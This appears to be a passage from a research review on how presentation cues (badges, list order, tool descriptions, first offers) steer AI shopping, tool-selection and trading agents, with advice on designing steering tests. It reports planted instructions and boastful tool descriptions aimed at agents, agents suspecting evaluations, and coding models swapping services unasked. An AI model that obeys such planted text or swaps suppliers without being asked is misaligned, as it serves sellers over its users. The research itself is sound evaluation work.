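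Participants didn't seem to regret their books. When the researchers offered a dollar instead, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of the people in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the dollar. This is some evidence that the persuaded readers got a book they liked. But the stakes were low, and a reader can enjoy many different novels. A chatbot that persuades someone to take an unsuitable loan could do much more harm.

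These results undermine user approval as a safeguard. As described earlier, product i's share of purchases depends on the chance pᵢ that the agent proposes it and the chance aᵢ that the user approves it. A company that favours a product can raise both. Suppose an agent proposes a sponsored stapler 40% of the time and each of three others 20% of the time, and users normally approve 80% of proposals. The sponsored stapler then gets 40% of sales. If a good sales pitch raises its approval rate to 95%, its share rises to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.48), or 44%, so the approval step adds to the steering.

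### Sellers who write for agents

Sellers who can't pay the company running the agent can still change their product descriptions. In another ACES experiment, Allouah and colleagues gave a model information about competitors' sales and asked it to improve one product's description. After a single rewrite, the product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on which model did the shopping. The rise was statistically significant in only a quarter of the experiments, but having a model rewrite a description costs almost nothing, and a seller who can test the results can discard the failures and try again.

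The average gain comes from changing one seller's text while the competitors' stay the same. If every seller does it, the gains can't add up, because market shares always total 100%. The choice formula used for ACES shows what would happen in a simple case. Suppose eight equally attractive staplers each have 12.5% of sales, and a rewrite raises one stapler's share by five points to 17.5%. The rewrite has multiplied that stapler's odds by about 1.48. If all eight sellers get the same improvement, each returns to

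1.48 / (8 × 1.48) = 12.5%

If seven sellers rewrite their descriptions and the eighth doesn't, the eighth falls to

1 / (1 + 7 × 1.48) ≈ 8.8%

Each seller therefore has a reason to rewrite, whatever the others do, even though sellers as a group gain nothing. Some rewrites work much better than others, so sales would still shift towards sellers with better writing models or more chances to test their text. Agents' preferences can also change suddenly, as they did with the Gemini update described earlier, so sellers might have to repeat the work for each new model.

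Whether buyers gain depends on what sellers add to their descriptions. If a seller adds that a stapler can staple forty sheets, agents can match it to users who need that, and choices improve as all sellers rewrite. If sellers add only praise, every stapler will eventually be praised, and the praise will no longer help agents tell good staplers from bad ones. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from the average gain in market share. To find out, they could have a model rewrite the descriptions using only facts they have checked, then compare the gains with those from unrestricted rewriting. Any extra gain from unrestricted rewriting would measure how much agents reward uninformative sales talk.

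## Choices of tools, code and trading partners

Companies that sell software services also write for agents. When an agent needs a weather forecast or a way to send an email, it may have several services to choose from, each with a description written by its maker. Agents make technical choices like these far more often than they buy things. Users are also less likely to notice these choices than a purchase, since most people never find out which weather service their agent called.

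### How a tool description reaches the model

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, set out the steps for tools that use MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools:

1. The harness asks each connected server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description, and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts.
2. The user sends a request.
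3. The harness joins each server's name to its tools' names and sends the whole list to the model along with the request.
4. The model replies with the name of one tool and a value for each input, and the harness runs that tool.

At step 4 the model has no access to the tools' code. It chooses based on each tool's server name, tool name, description and schema. Developers write the labels for their own tools and the harness sets the order in which the tools are listed, so both can influence the choice. When the catalogue is very large, a search first picks a shortlist of tools whose descriptions resemble the request.

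Developers describe the same job in many ways. Li and colleagues found 169 tools named `send_email` in a collection of 367,174 MCP tools, and those 169 had 78 different sets of inputs.

### Two weather tools, in both orders

Suppose a harness offers two weather tools, A and B, which return the same forecast at the same price. An evaluator sends the model 100 weather requests with A listed first, then the same 100 with B listed first. The results below are invented:

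| Order of the list | Model calls A | Model calls B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 90 | 10 |
| B, then A | 20 | 80 |

Moving A from second place to first raises its selection rate by 70 percentage points. Averaged over both orders, the model calls A 55% of the time, so it also slightly favours A regardless of position. The odds of calling A are 9 to 1 when it comes first and 1 to 4 when it comes second. Both figures follow if being A multiplies the odds by 1.5, coming first multiplies them by 6, and coming second divides them by 6, because 1.5 × 6 = 9 and 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. An evaluator who tested only one order would have found a strong preference for whichever tool came first.

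Real results can be more lopsided than this. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools with identical descriptions and inputs. GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of test cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never used the second correctly.

Li and colleagues found much the same in August and September 2026 with GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, all with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models chose the first one in at least 92% of trials. Position matters less in most of the shopping experiments, probably because products usually differ in ways the model can use to choose.

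When the tools are equally good, as with the staplers, their order doesn't harm the user. But the maker of the second tool loses nearly all its calls, and often revenue too, since many makers charge per call. The user is also worse off if the first tool is slow or unreliable, which the list may not show.

### Which descriptions win

Li and colleagues also tested what can outweigh position. They wrote 50 requests for each of five tasks, offered two, three or five tools that could all do the job, and changed one field at a time. The schema had the largest and most consistent effect. In the weather task, for instance, all five models preferred a tool whose input was called `location` to one whose input was called `input`. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the weakest preference, with a coefficient of 1.78. By the same choice formula that Allouah and colleagues used for shopping, one `location` tool competing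 with two `input` tools would get

e^1.78 / (e^1.78 + 2) ≈ 75%

of the calls, leaving position aside, when an even split would give it 33%.

Some of these preferences make sense. In the email task, renaming the input `to` as `recipient_id` cut a tool's share to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. A "recipient ID" could be an account number, and the user had supplied an email address. When the researchers added the same short explanation of the field to both tools, the penalty largely disappeared. So the models were probably making a reasonable guess about which tool would work. But the guess was wrong, since both tools worked, and a developer who happened to name the field `recipient_id` would have lost almost all their traffic.

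The name `recipient_id` could also make an agent fail. Some users asked to copy in a second person, which only one of the two tools could do. All five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when it also used the name `recipient_id`, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it only 53% to 67% of the time, and otherwise called the tool that couldn't copy in a second person.

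Boasting in a tool's description also makes a model more likely to choose it. Faghih and colleagues added a sentence to one tool's description saying that it was the most effective function and that the model should call it whenever possible. They tested both orders, so position couldn't explain the result. GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and an otherwise identical one in 10.5%. The instruction to call the tool whenever possible is close to a prompt injection, but with only the claim to be the most effective, the ratio was still more than four to one.

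GPT-4.1 handled 78.9% of the requests correctly with the boast present and 81.0% in the test with two identical tools. A benchmark that reported only this rate would have shown the two-point drop, but not that the model used one tool seven times as often as the other.

Writing a fuller description is a more honest way to compete, but the advantage may disappear once most tools have one. In the email task, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini and DeepSeek favoured tools whose descriptions explained their inputs when only a minority did so. When most descriptions did, none of the three favoured them, and Gemini preferred tools with brief descriptions.

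### Shared favourites and a possible fix

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, used real services from a commercial marketplace. They put together ten groups of five interchangeable services, including one for weather forecasts, wrote 100 requests per group, and rotated each list so that every service came first equally often. Their measure of bias is

δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/5|

where Pᵢ is the share of calls that service i receives. If one service gets 60% and the other four get 10% each, δ is 0.4, meaning that 40% of the calls would have to move to make the shares equal. Across seven models, the average δ ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. When no service was a clear favourite, the models tended to go by position instead.

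GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model tended to favour the same services. This should worry the makers of these services, because a service that one model doesn't choose may not be chosen by the others either.

Part of the preference may come from training. The researchers trained a small Qwen model further on about 3.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text that kept mentioning a single service, and that service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Studies of shopping agents had only speculated that training data shapes such preferences, whereas this experiment varied the data. The result also means that shuffling the list and standardising the descriptions wouldn't remove every advantage.

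Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a second model discard the tools that can't do the job and picking one of the rest at random. With GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the combined measure of service and position bias from 0.38 to 0.09. The filter almost never kept an unsuitable tool, but it dropped about 11% of the suitable ones. Picking at random is fair to the tools' providers, but it serves the user well only if the remaining tools are equally good. If one weather service is down every other day, a biased agent that avoids it is better for the user than a random pick.

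### Libraries and cloud services

A coding agent's choice of library can last for years, so it matters more than the choice of a tool for a single weather lookup. But the evidence on library choice is much weaker. Most studies record which libraries models prefer without testing whether the way a library is presented changes the choice.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) summarises several earlier findings. Models that write code tend to choose widely used libraries over less popular ones that do the same job. They also favour particular cloud providers, and sometimes replace a service in existing code without being asked. This last behaviour is the most troubling, because a user who asked for a small repair could end up with a new supplier. But these results come from models generating code directly, and an agent that can install a library and run tests might choose differently.

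*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined the code changes that agents proposed to real projects. The agents chose libraries commonly used in each programming language, such as `numpy` and `pandas` in Python. When they added a new dependency, it was usually for testing or development tools. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but the study only observed the agents' choices, so it can't show what caused them.

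Preferring popular libraries is often sensible, since more people have found and fixed their bugs. But *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) describes a possible feedback loop in which models learn from code that uses popular libraries and then write more of it, so a better new library may never become widely used.

The tool experiments come closest to testing whether a library's promotional claims affect an agent's choice. Programmers often judge a project by its stars on GitHub, which work like bookmarks. When Faghih and colleagues added "Over 1,000 Github stars" to a tool's description, GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 59.1% of cases and the competing tool in 50.0% (it sometimes called both). A claim of 10,000 stars did no better, at 57.0% and 51.2%, and both claims barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's choices.

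A coding agent may also spend little time on a library's publicity. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that 60.5% of agents' observed documentation use involved files that exist because of agents, mainly instruction files and the agents' own working notes. If those files affect which library an agent chooses, the user's team has more control over what influences the choice than a shopper has over a product page. The study did not establish how reading documentation affects the code that agents write.

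*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) proposes an experiment on the files used to configure coding agents. In one part, researchers would tell agents to use an outside library without naming one, then count how often the agents choose the same one. This would measure how concentrated the choices are, but to find the cause, researchers would still have to change how the libraries are described or ordered.

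### When offers arrive one at a time

A model receives its list of tools all at once, but offers in a market may arrive one after another, so an agent can accept the first before receiving the second.

Microsoft researchers built a simulated market to study agents on both sides of a sale. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents look for Mexican restaurants or building contractors that meet a list of requirements. They search, send messages, receive offers from the businesses' agents, and pay. The customer's gain from a deal is

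U = V × F − P

where V is what the order is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the deal meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V is set at twice the average price. If a meal costs $20 on average, it is worth $40, so a suitable offer at $25 leaves the customer $15 better off and one at $18 leaves them $22 better off. A $15 meal that lacks a required dish is a loss of $15.

All the models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Even in the most balanced case, hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. But position in the search results had little effect on the stronger models, which chose each position about equally often when the researchers moved identical businesses up and down the list.

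When an agent accepts the first good-enough offer, like the homeowner in Simon's example, its result depends on which offer arrives first. Accepting early can be sensible when waiting has drawbacks. But these agents had instructions to find the lowest price that met every requirement, and an agent that pays $25 before the $18 offer arrives has cost its user $7. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would gain more by answering faster than by improving what they sell. A harness could block payment until every contacted business had replied or a deadline had passed, which seems worth testing.

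The experiment also suggests that tests of attacks may not cover steering, because a model can resist manipulation and prompt injection while the timing of an offer largely decides its choice. Some restaurants made up awards, invented customer reviews, spread rumours of food poisoning at their competitors, or planted instructions for the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but in some conditions it took the first offer 100% of the time.

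More options didn't help either. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact less suitable businesses and then accept their early offers, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

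Two other simulations suggest the same thing. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a trading session influenced the opening offers of agents on the other side of the market, even though they didn't have to respond to it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compared agents with people in a market for expert services. A larger share of the agents took part, but their trade was concentrated on fewer sellers.

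### Borrowing and trading

Two experiments in finance changed only the presentation. The agents in both took actions, but only in a simulation, and they ran on small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) that are far weaker than current leading ones.

Victoria Ruojie Li (2026), in *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*, gave 15 agents the same three options in every round: borrow to buy more of a digital token, sell tokens to repay debt, or do nothing. In each of 12 markets, all the agents saw the options in one randomly assigned order, while in 12 matching markets they saw a mixture of orders.

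Markets that listed borrowing first ended with 58% more debt than markets that listed repayment first. No lender lost money during the runs, but Li calculated that if the token's price fell by 30%, lenders would lose about four times as much in the borrowing-first markets ($630 per market against $151). Losses grow faster than debt because lenders lose money only when a borrower owes more than the tokens would sell for, and extra debt pushes more borrowers past that point.

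A limit on borrowing didn't cancel the effect. It blocked many of the extra loans, but no rule made anyone sell tokens to repay, so the difference in repayments stayed almost the same. On average, the shared-order markets took on about as much debt as the mixed-order ones, but their results varied about twice as much. Showing agents the options in different orders would therefore make the market as a whole more stable, even if each borrower still tended to choose whatever came first.

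Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, wrote two versions of each company announcement. Both stated the same facts, but one added a favourable and an unfavourable comment. Over six events, the comments shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from one family of models to another, and 14% in a repeat with different wording. Every family traded less on average, and net buying fell from about six shares per market to roughly none. The version with comments was also longer, and there was no neutral version of equal length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of opinion from the effect of extra text.

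These results show that the way options are presented can affect where money goes when agents make the decisions. They don't show how large the effect would be at a bank that used a leading model and checked its trades. The payday-loan test described earlier is closer to the financial choices an ordinary user faces, but the models in that test only gave advice and couldn't take out a loan.

### Decisions without good evidence

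Health is the largest gap. Medical tests of language models mostly score written answers to questions, which is useful for judging a chatbot but does not measure how an agent chooses from a list of clinics or a queue of patients. No experiment appears to have kept the medical facts fixed, changed their order or labels, and recorded which appointment an agent booked or which patient it flagged. The tool studies give some reason to run one. If two services can retrieve a patient's records and only one includes allergies, an agent that picks the service with the clearer input name could fetch the incomplete record.

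There is no comparable evidence on how agents sort messages either, although they already do it. The word "urgent" in a sender's subject line is a cue much like a best-seller badge. An experiment could present the same 50 emails in different orders, add "urgent" to randomly chosen subject lines, and record which emails the agent brings to its user's attention.

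## How far the experiments carry over, and what an adequate test would need

Nobody has run that email experiment, so predictions about how an agent would sort an inbox have to be extrapolated from experiments with staplers and weather tools. Even predictions about shopping require some extrapolation, because the figures come from test shops, short requests and models that companies have mostly replaced. Some of these differences probably make the measured steering effects larger than they would be in ordinary use, and others smaller, so it would be a mistake to discount every figure by the same amount.

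### Why some effects may be too large

The agents in ABxLab had to buy one of two products and couldn't ask the user a question, leave without buying, or look for a third product. Cherep and colleagues accept that this limits how far their exact estimates apply to richer settings. For most models, the inserted sentences also had their largest effects when the two products had matching ratings and prices, which is rare in real choices.

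Vague requests probably enlarge the effects too, because an agent with less to go on is more likely to choose by badge or position. Judging by the ACES prompt that mentioned price, agents are harder to steer than the main figures suggest when shoppers say what they want, unless shoppers ask for the experts' choice.

The exact wording of the request also matters. Buecheler and colleagues repeated some of their tests with four phrasings of the same request. Stronger popularity claims always beat weaker ones, but the price equivalents of the strongest cues moved by up to about eight percentage points, and two cues swapped places under one phrasing. An estimate such as "this sentence is worth 12.9% of the price" is therefore only a rough guide to the sentence's effect under another prompt.

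### Why others may be too small

Researchers usually write their cues in advance and report the average effect, but a seller can test several and keep the best. Buecheler and colleagues imitated this by scoring nine sentences on five pairs of headphones, picking the winner and measuring it again in fresh trials. The winner's price equivalent was 13.3 points higher than the average of the nine. Sellers can also match a claim to the product. On a coffee machine, "Recommended by audio experts" was worth about 2% of the price, while a version that named suitable experts was worth about 22%.

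A real product page can carry several cues. When the same researchers combined a popularity claim, an endorsement and a scarcity claim, they found no sign that the cues weakened or strengthened one another. With only six pairs of products, they couldn't rule out a moderate interaction, but the result suggests that a seller gains from each extra cue.

### Long tasks, newer models and suspicious agents

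Task length could also make the effects larger or smaller. An ABxLab run involved at most one purchase, while a long task may contain many open choices. Suppose a task has six open choices, and the way options are presented has a 10% chance of changing each one. If the choices are independent, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. But a longer task also gives the agent time to notice a bad choice and reverse it, especially in programming, where a failed test may expose the mistake.

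The effects aren't reliably smaller in newer models either. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) adapted the grocery experiment to decision models, a new class of model that picks from a list of options without writing any text. They tested Jev from TypeSafe AI, Decision-1 from Microsoft and d1 from Liquid AI. The three models kept the preselected product in 97.5% to 99.9% of purchases and chose the product with the satisfaction label in 75% to 96%.

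All three decision models followed defaults more than labels, while the language models in the original experiment followed labels more on average. A run took about six seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent, which gives companies a good reason to switch to decision models, but they may lose some of the resistance to preselected boxes that reasoning had provided. The comparison is only approximate because the two experiments used slightly different instructions and browser software.

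Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and test shops give them reason to suspect one. In the grocery experiment, Halimeh and colleagues sent agents to a web address that no real supermarket would use, because it points to the computer running the browser.

How often agents say they suspect a test depends heavily on the model. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that had to balance honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, examined 350 agent records from seven models. Two DeepSeek models suspected an evaluation in 68% to 74% of their records, and each of the other five did so in at most a fifth. Suspicious agents deceived others at a slightly different rate from the rest, mostly because so many of them were DeepSeek models, which deceived at a similar rate whether or not they were suspicious. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) also found that agents often described a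 task as a test and that this sometimes shaped what they tried, although the researchers doubt it was the main cause of what the agents did.

Both studies concern misconduct, and suspicion of being tested could affect shopping quite differently. An agent that suspects a test might ignore a badge because it takes the badge for a trap, or choose the badged product because that looks like the expected answer. An experiment could randomly assign agents to a page that looks like either a working shop or an obvious mock-up, keep the products and badges the same, and compare the steering effects. This would be better than comparing suspicious agents with unsuspicious ones, which wouldn't settle the question because the two groups may consist of different models. The experiment would still miss any suspicion that both pages arouse.

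### Why a result belongs to a whole system

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested how much an agent's results depend on its configuration. Their agents had to find and operate published scientific models, such as one that estimates a galaxy's redshift (how far its light has stretched on the way to Earth) from images. The researchers varied the information in the instructions, the use of reasoning, how firmly the prompt asked the agent to check its work, the time allowed and the size of the model. They ran all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks. Follow-up experiments brought the total to 18,240 runs.

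The table shows the effects on the three tasks where the specialist model was better than the agent's own model. Each figure is the gap between the best and worst average scores as one setting changes, divided by the typical variation between identical runs.

| What varied | Classifying DNA | Estimating redshift | Folding RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information given | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model size | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
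| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time allowed | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Request to check the work | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information mattered most on every task, partly because the researchers varied it from no help to a full recipe, while the time limit ranged only from 5 to 20 minutes. The ranking also depended on the model, and time mattered most when they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5. More time could lower the average score of the smaller models, although it helped more of their runs finish.

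The fourth task was the closest to an open choice. The agent had to answer 152 astronomy questions, either by itself or by using a specialist astronomy model. Its own model got about 97% right and the specialist 67%, yet 99.8% of runs used the specialist, and average accuracy was 68.5%. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents may have deferred to the specialist's apparent authority or never tested their own answers.

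These tasks had right answers and no badges, so their effect sizes don't apply to shopping. But their results make it risky to attribute an agent's behavior to the model alone, as do the shopping experiments. In ACES, giving Claude one added sentence about price changed the agent's response to position more than replacing Claude with GPT-4.1 did. So "Claude Sonnet 4 prefers the top row" is shorthand for a finding about Claude with a particular prompt, page and set of tools.

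The harness is part of that system, but its effects are easy to exaggerate. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses and, unlike most earlier researchers, also repeated the runs with nothing changed. On the hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of task outcomes, and so did repeating a run in the same harness. There were exceptions. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one Qwen model and 14 points above one of them with a DeepSeek model.

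Other evidence is also mixed. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that the best harness for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed from one benchmark to another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 62,808 runs in which the harness had little effect on measured safety when the test format stayed the same.

All these studies measured success or safety, so the effect of harnesses on steering is still largely unknown, but two findings give reason to expect an effect. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, found that training made a model's preferences specific to the harness it was trained in. When Buecheler and colleagues gave Jev the same product details as structured data instead of ordinary text, the price equivalent of a strong best-seller claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%.

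### Evidence from real transactions

Field evidence could show which of these differences matter in practice, but there is very little of it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold real goods on behalf of employees in a week-long classified-ads marketplace. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the four versions of the market, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus sellers earned $2.68 more on average for the same item, a noticeable gap given that the average deal was worth about $22.

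The experiment shows that the choice of agent can affect what people pay or receive for real goods. It doesn't show whether a badge or a list order would have changed the deals, because Anthropic randomised the models but not the presentation.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a much larger field experiment, which ran from May to September 2026 and randomly assigned visitors on 100 shopping sites to different sales agents or to none. The agents worked for the shops and the customers were people, so the experiment provides no evidence about buying agents, but it shows that a randomised test on live sites is feasible. The sales agents all ran in the same software, with the same chat window and greeting, so that comparing two of them would isolate the effect of the model.

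No published field experiment appears to have randomised a cue, such as product order, that buying agents encounter on a live site. A company that runs such an agent could do this without any shop's help, because its harness already handles the page before the model receives it. The company could shuffle the products that meet the user's request, record the order and compare the purchases. This would cost almost nothing and would probably harm few users, since the shop's own order may reflect advertising. But publishing the results would show competitors and regulators how easily the company's agent could be steered, which may be why no such test seems to have been published.

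### Building an adequate test

An adequate test would start with choices that people really delegate. Song and colleagues took the 17 subject areas of AgentHabit from categories of real Claude use and kept requests that an agent could reasonably handle in several ways. They also gave a simulated user private facts that the agent could ask about. A test of steering could do the same. For example, the simulated user might ask for a stapler under $10 and reveal only when asked that it must staple forty sheets at once. Two people could independently mark which products they would accept, and the evaluator would keep only the requests with at least two acceptable products.

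The evaluator would then change one cue at a time, put it on each product equally often and randomise the order. If the cue is a sentence, the test also needs a control sentence. In one of Buecheler and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o chose the product with a neutral factual sentence almost 100% of the time when the other product had no extra sentence. That preference disappeared once the price rose by about 2%, but a test that used only equal prices would have made the neutral sentence look like a powerful cue. The mere presence of an extra sentence may also explain some of the effects in ABxLab, because its control pages had no added sentence. It can't explain all of them, since sentences such as "This product cannot be returned" made agents less likely to choose a product.

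Each comparison should include several phrasings of the request, at least two harnesses and more than one version of the model. In half of the trials, the user should state a preference, such as a tight budget, so the evaluator can tell whether the cue overrides it. The evaluator should also rerun some trials unchanged to learn how much the choices vary on their own.

An adequate test would give people the same trials as the agent, including the matched-product trials that ABxLab's human participants never received. It would also have people shop for a stranger under the same instruction as the agent, so that knowing their own tastes gives them no advantage.

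### What to report

The first quantity is the steering effect. It can hide changes that cancel out, so the evaluator should also report how many choices flipped. Suppose the evaluator runs each set-up with and without a badge. Let b be the share of set-ups in which the agent switches to the badged product when the badge appears, and c the share in which it switches away. Then

steering effect = b − c

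share of choices that flip = b + c

A model can have similar success rates in two harnesses but succeed on different cases. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared one Qwen model's success in two harnesses on 570 cases. The model succeeded only in the first harness in 75 cases and only in the second in 59. The success rates differed by 2.8 points, but the outcome changed in 23.5% of cases.

The useful figure is how much more often a model changes its choice with the cue than in unchanged reruns. A high share of changed choices doesn't by itself prove that the cue did anything, because a model that picks between two staplers at random will change its choice in half of all reruns. Without the unchanged reruns, Liu and Han could not have told that most harness changes made little difference.

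The third quantity is the loss to the user, which can be calculated when the value of the options is known. It is the amount by which the average value of the agent's choices, net of price, falls when the cue is added. If two identical staplers cost $5 and $9, and a badge on the $9 one raises its share of the agent's choices from 10% to 30%, the user loses 0.20 × $4 = $0.80 per purchase on average. The calculation works for identical products and for clear breaches of the user's wishes, but not for a choice between two novels, whose value to the user isn't known.

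A price equivalent can help when the value is unknown, but it doesn't measure loss. The best-seller sentence shifted GPT-4o's choices as much as a price difference of about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones, and some of that shift could be a sensible response to real information about the product. A price equivalent can also be large because price has little effect on the model's choices. When two products were identical except that one cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one 1% of the time and Amazon's Nova Micro chose it 44% of the time. Evaluators should therefore publish the results of this price test alongside the price equivalent.

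### How many trials it takes

Suppose an agent chooses a stapler 50% of the time without a badge, and an evaluator wants to detect a rise to 60%. By convention, the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The number of independent trials needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.10² ≈ 385

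where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Detecting a rise to 55% would take about 1,560 trials in each condition, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number.

Trials that share a product aren't independent, since an agent that chooses a stapler once will probably choose it again. If each condition uses its own products, with m trials per product and a correlation of ρ between trials on the same product, the evaluator must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 trials per product and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9, so each condition needs about 1,120 trials spread over 56 products. Extra trials per product can't make up for having too few products. With six products and the same correlation, even a million trials give no more information than 6 / 0.1 = 60 independent ones.

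Using the same products in both conditions helps, because each product's general popularity then cancels out. Liu and Han likewise gave every harness the same tasks, and with 445 tasks they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. But a cue may still work better on some products than on others. Buecheler and colleagues measured the price equivalent of one best-seller claim on six pairs of headphones, and it ranged from 10% to more than 26%. They ran 1,152 trials per condition and still warn that their margins of error may be too narrow.

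The cost is manageable for a company but less so for a university group. Two conditions of 1,120 trials would cost under $3 with decision models, if each trial cost as much as one of Kaltenpoth and colleagues' grocery runs. Language models cost 60 to 280 times as much by their estimate, or roughly $160 to $750 per comparison. Testing five cues, four models, three harnesses and three phrasings would take 180 such comparisons and cost between $29,000 and $135,000. An evaluator who varies everything at once, as Wiedmann and colleagues did, needs far fewer trials to find the average effect of each cue, because every trial counts towards several comparisons. Testing whether a cue works differently in one harness still takes a large sample in that harness.

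### Putting the results to use

Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that would show each model's choice profile, meaning how it responds to position, price, ratings and badges, instead of ranking models from best to worst. Developers could include these profiles in their system cards, which currently concentrate on ability, misuse and attacks. Purchases are easy to count, but broader profiles take more work. For AgentHabit, a judging model labelled 4,644 task records on 23 scales, three times each, for a total of about 320,000 judgements.

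Sellers can also use a profile to learn which cues work. Buecheler and colleagues released their test sentences and records but withheld a ready-made collection of optimised descriptions, which slows a determined seller only a little. Profiles also go out of date, and one model's profile may not apply to a related model. Song and colleagues found that the GPT-5.6 models behaved very similarly, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differed considerably.

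A company could catch outdated profiles by logging the model version, the harness version, the options in the order the agent received them, and the final choice. A change in real purchases might only mean that a shop had redesigned its page, so the company would also need to rerun a fixed set of test choices after every update. Popular coding harnesses release more than two updates a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. At two a day, a test with a 5% risk of false alarms would raise about 36 false alarms a year, so the company would have to repeat the test after any surprising result before acting on it. The logs would also record what people buy, and more detailed logs would create a greater privacy risk.

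A second check before expensive or irreversible actions could protect users directly. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules, using five harnesses. A harness with a reviewer had the highest average share of correct cases, at 92.1%, compared with 87.3% for the lowest. This modest gain varied between models. Asking an agent to check its own work seems to do even less. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, agents given the strictest request to verify compared their answer with some reference in 22% of runs, up from 19%. A tool that scored the answer roughly tripled that share and improved the results, but runs took longer and cost more.

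That tool had access to the correct answers, which don't exist for an open choice. A reviewer may also have the same favourites as the agent, just as the models that chose between online services shared favourites. A more mechanical check is to run the choice again with the options in reverse order and the badges removed, and to consult the user if the answer changes. This roughly doubles the computation needed for the decision. It would catch an agent that always takes the first stapler, but not one that always buys a particular brand for no good reason.

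Machine-readable labels would make the badge check easier. A shop could mark each cue in its product data with who awarded it, on what basis and whether anyone paid. The main difficulties would be getting shops to agree on a format and checking what they declare, since a seller who invents a best-seller badge can invent its source too. Labels could also backfire if the model only reads them, as the stronger pull of badges in the ACES product list suggests. The harness would need to act on the labels itself, for example by removing paid endorsements before the model chooses. It would also have to shuffle the list, since the products would still appear in some order.
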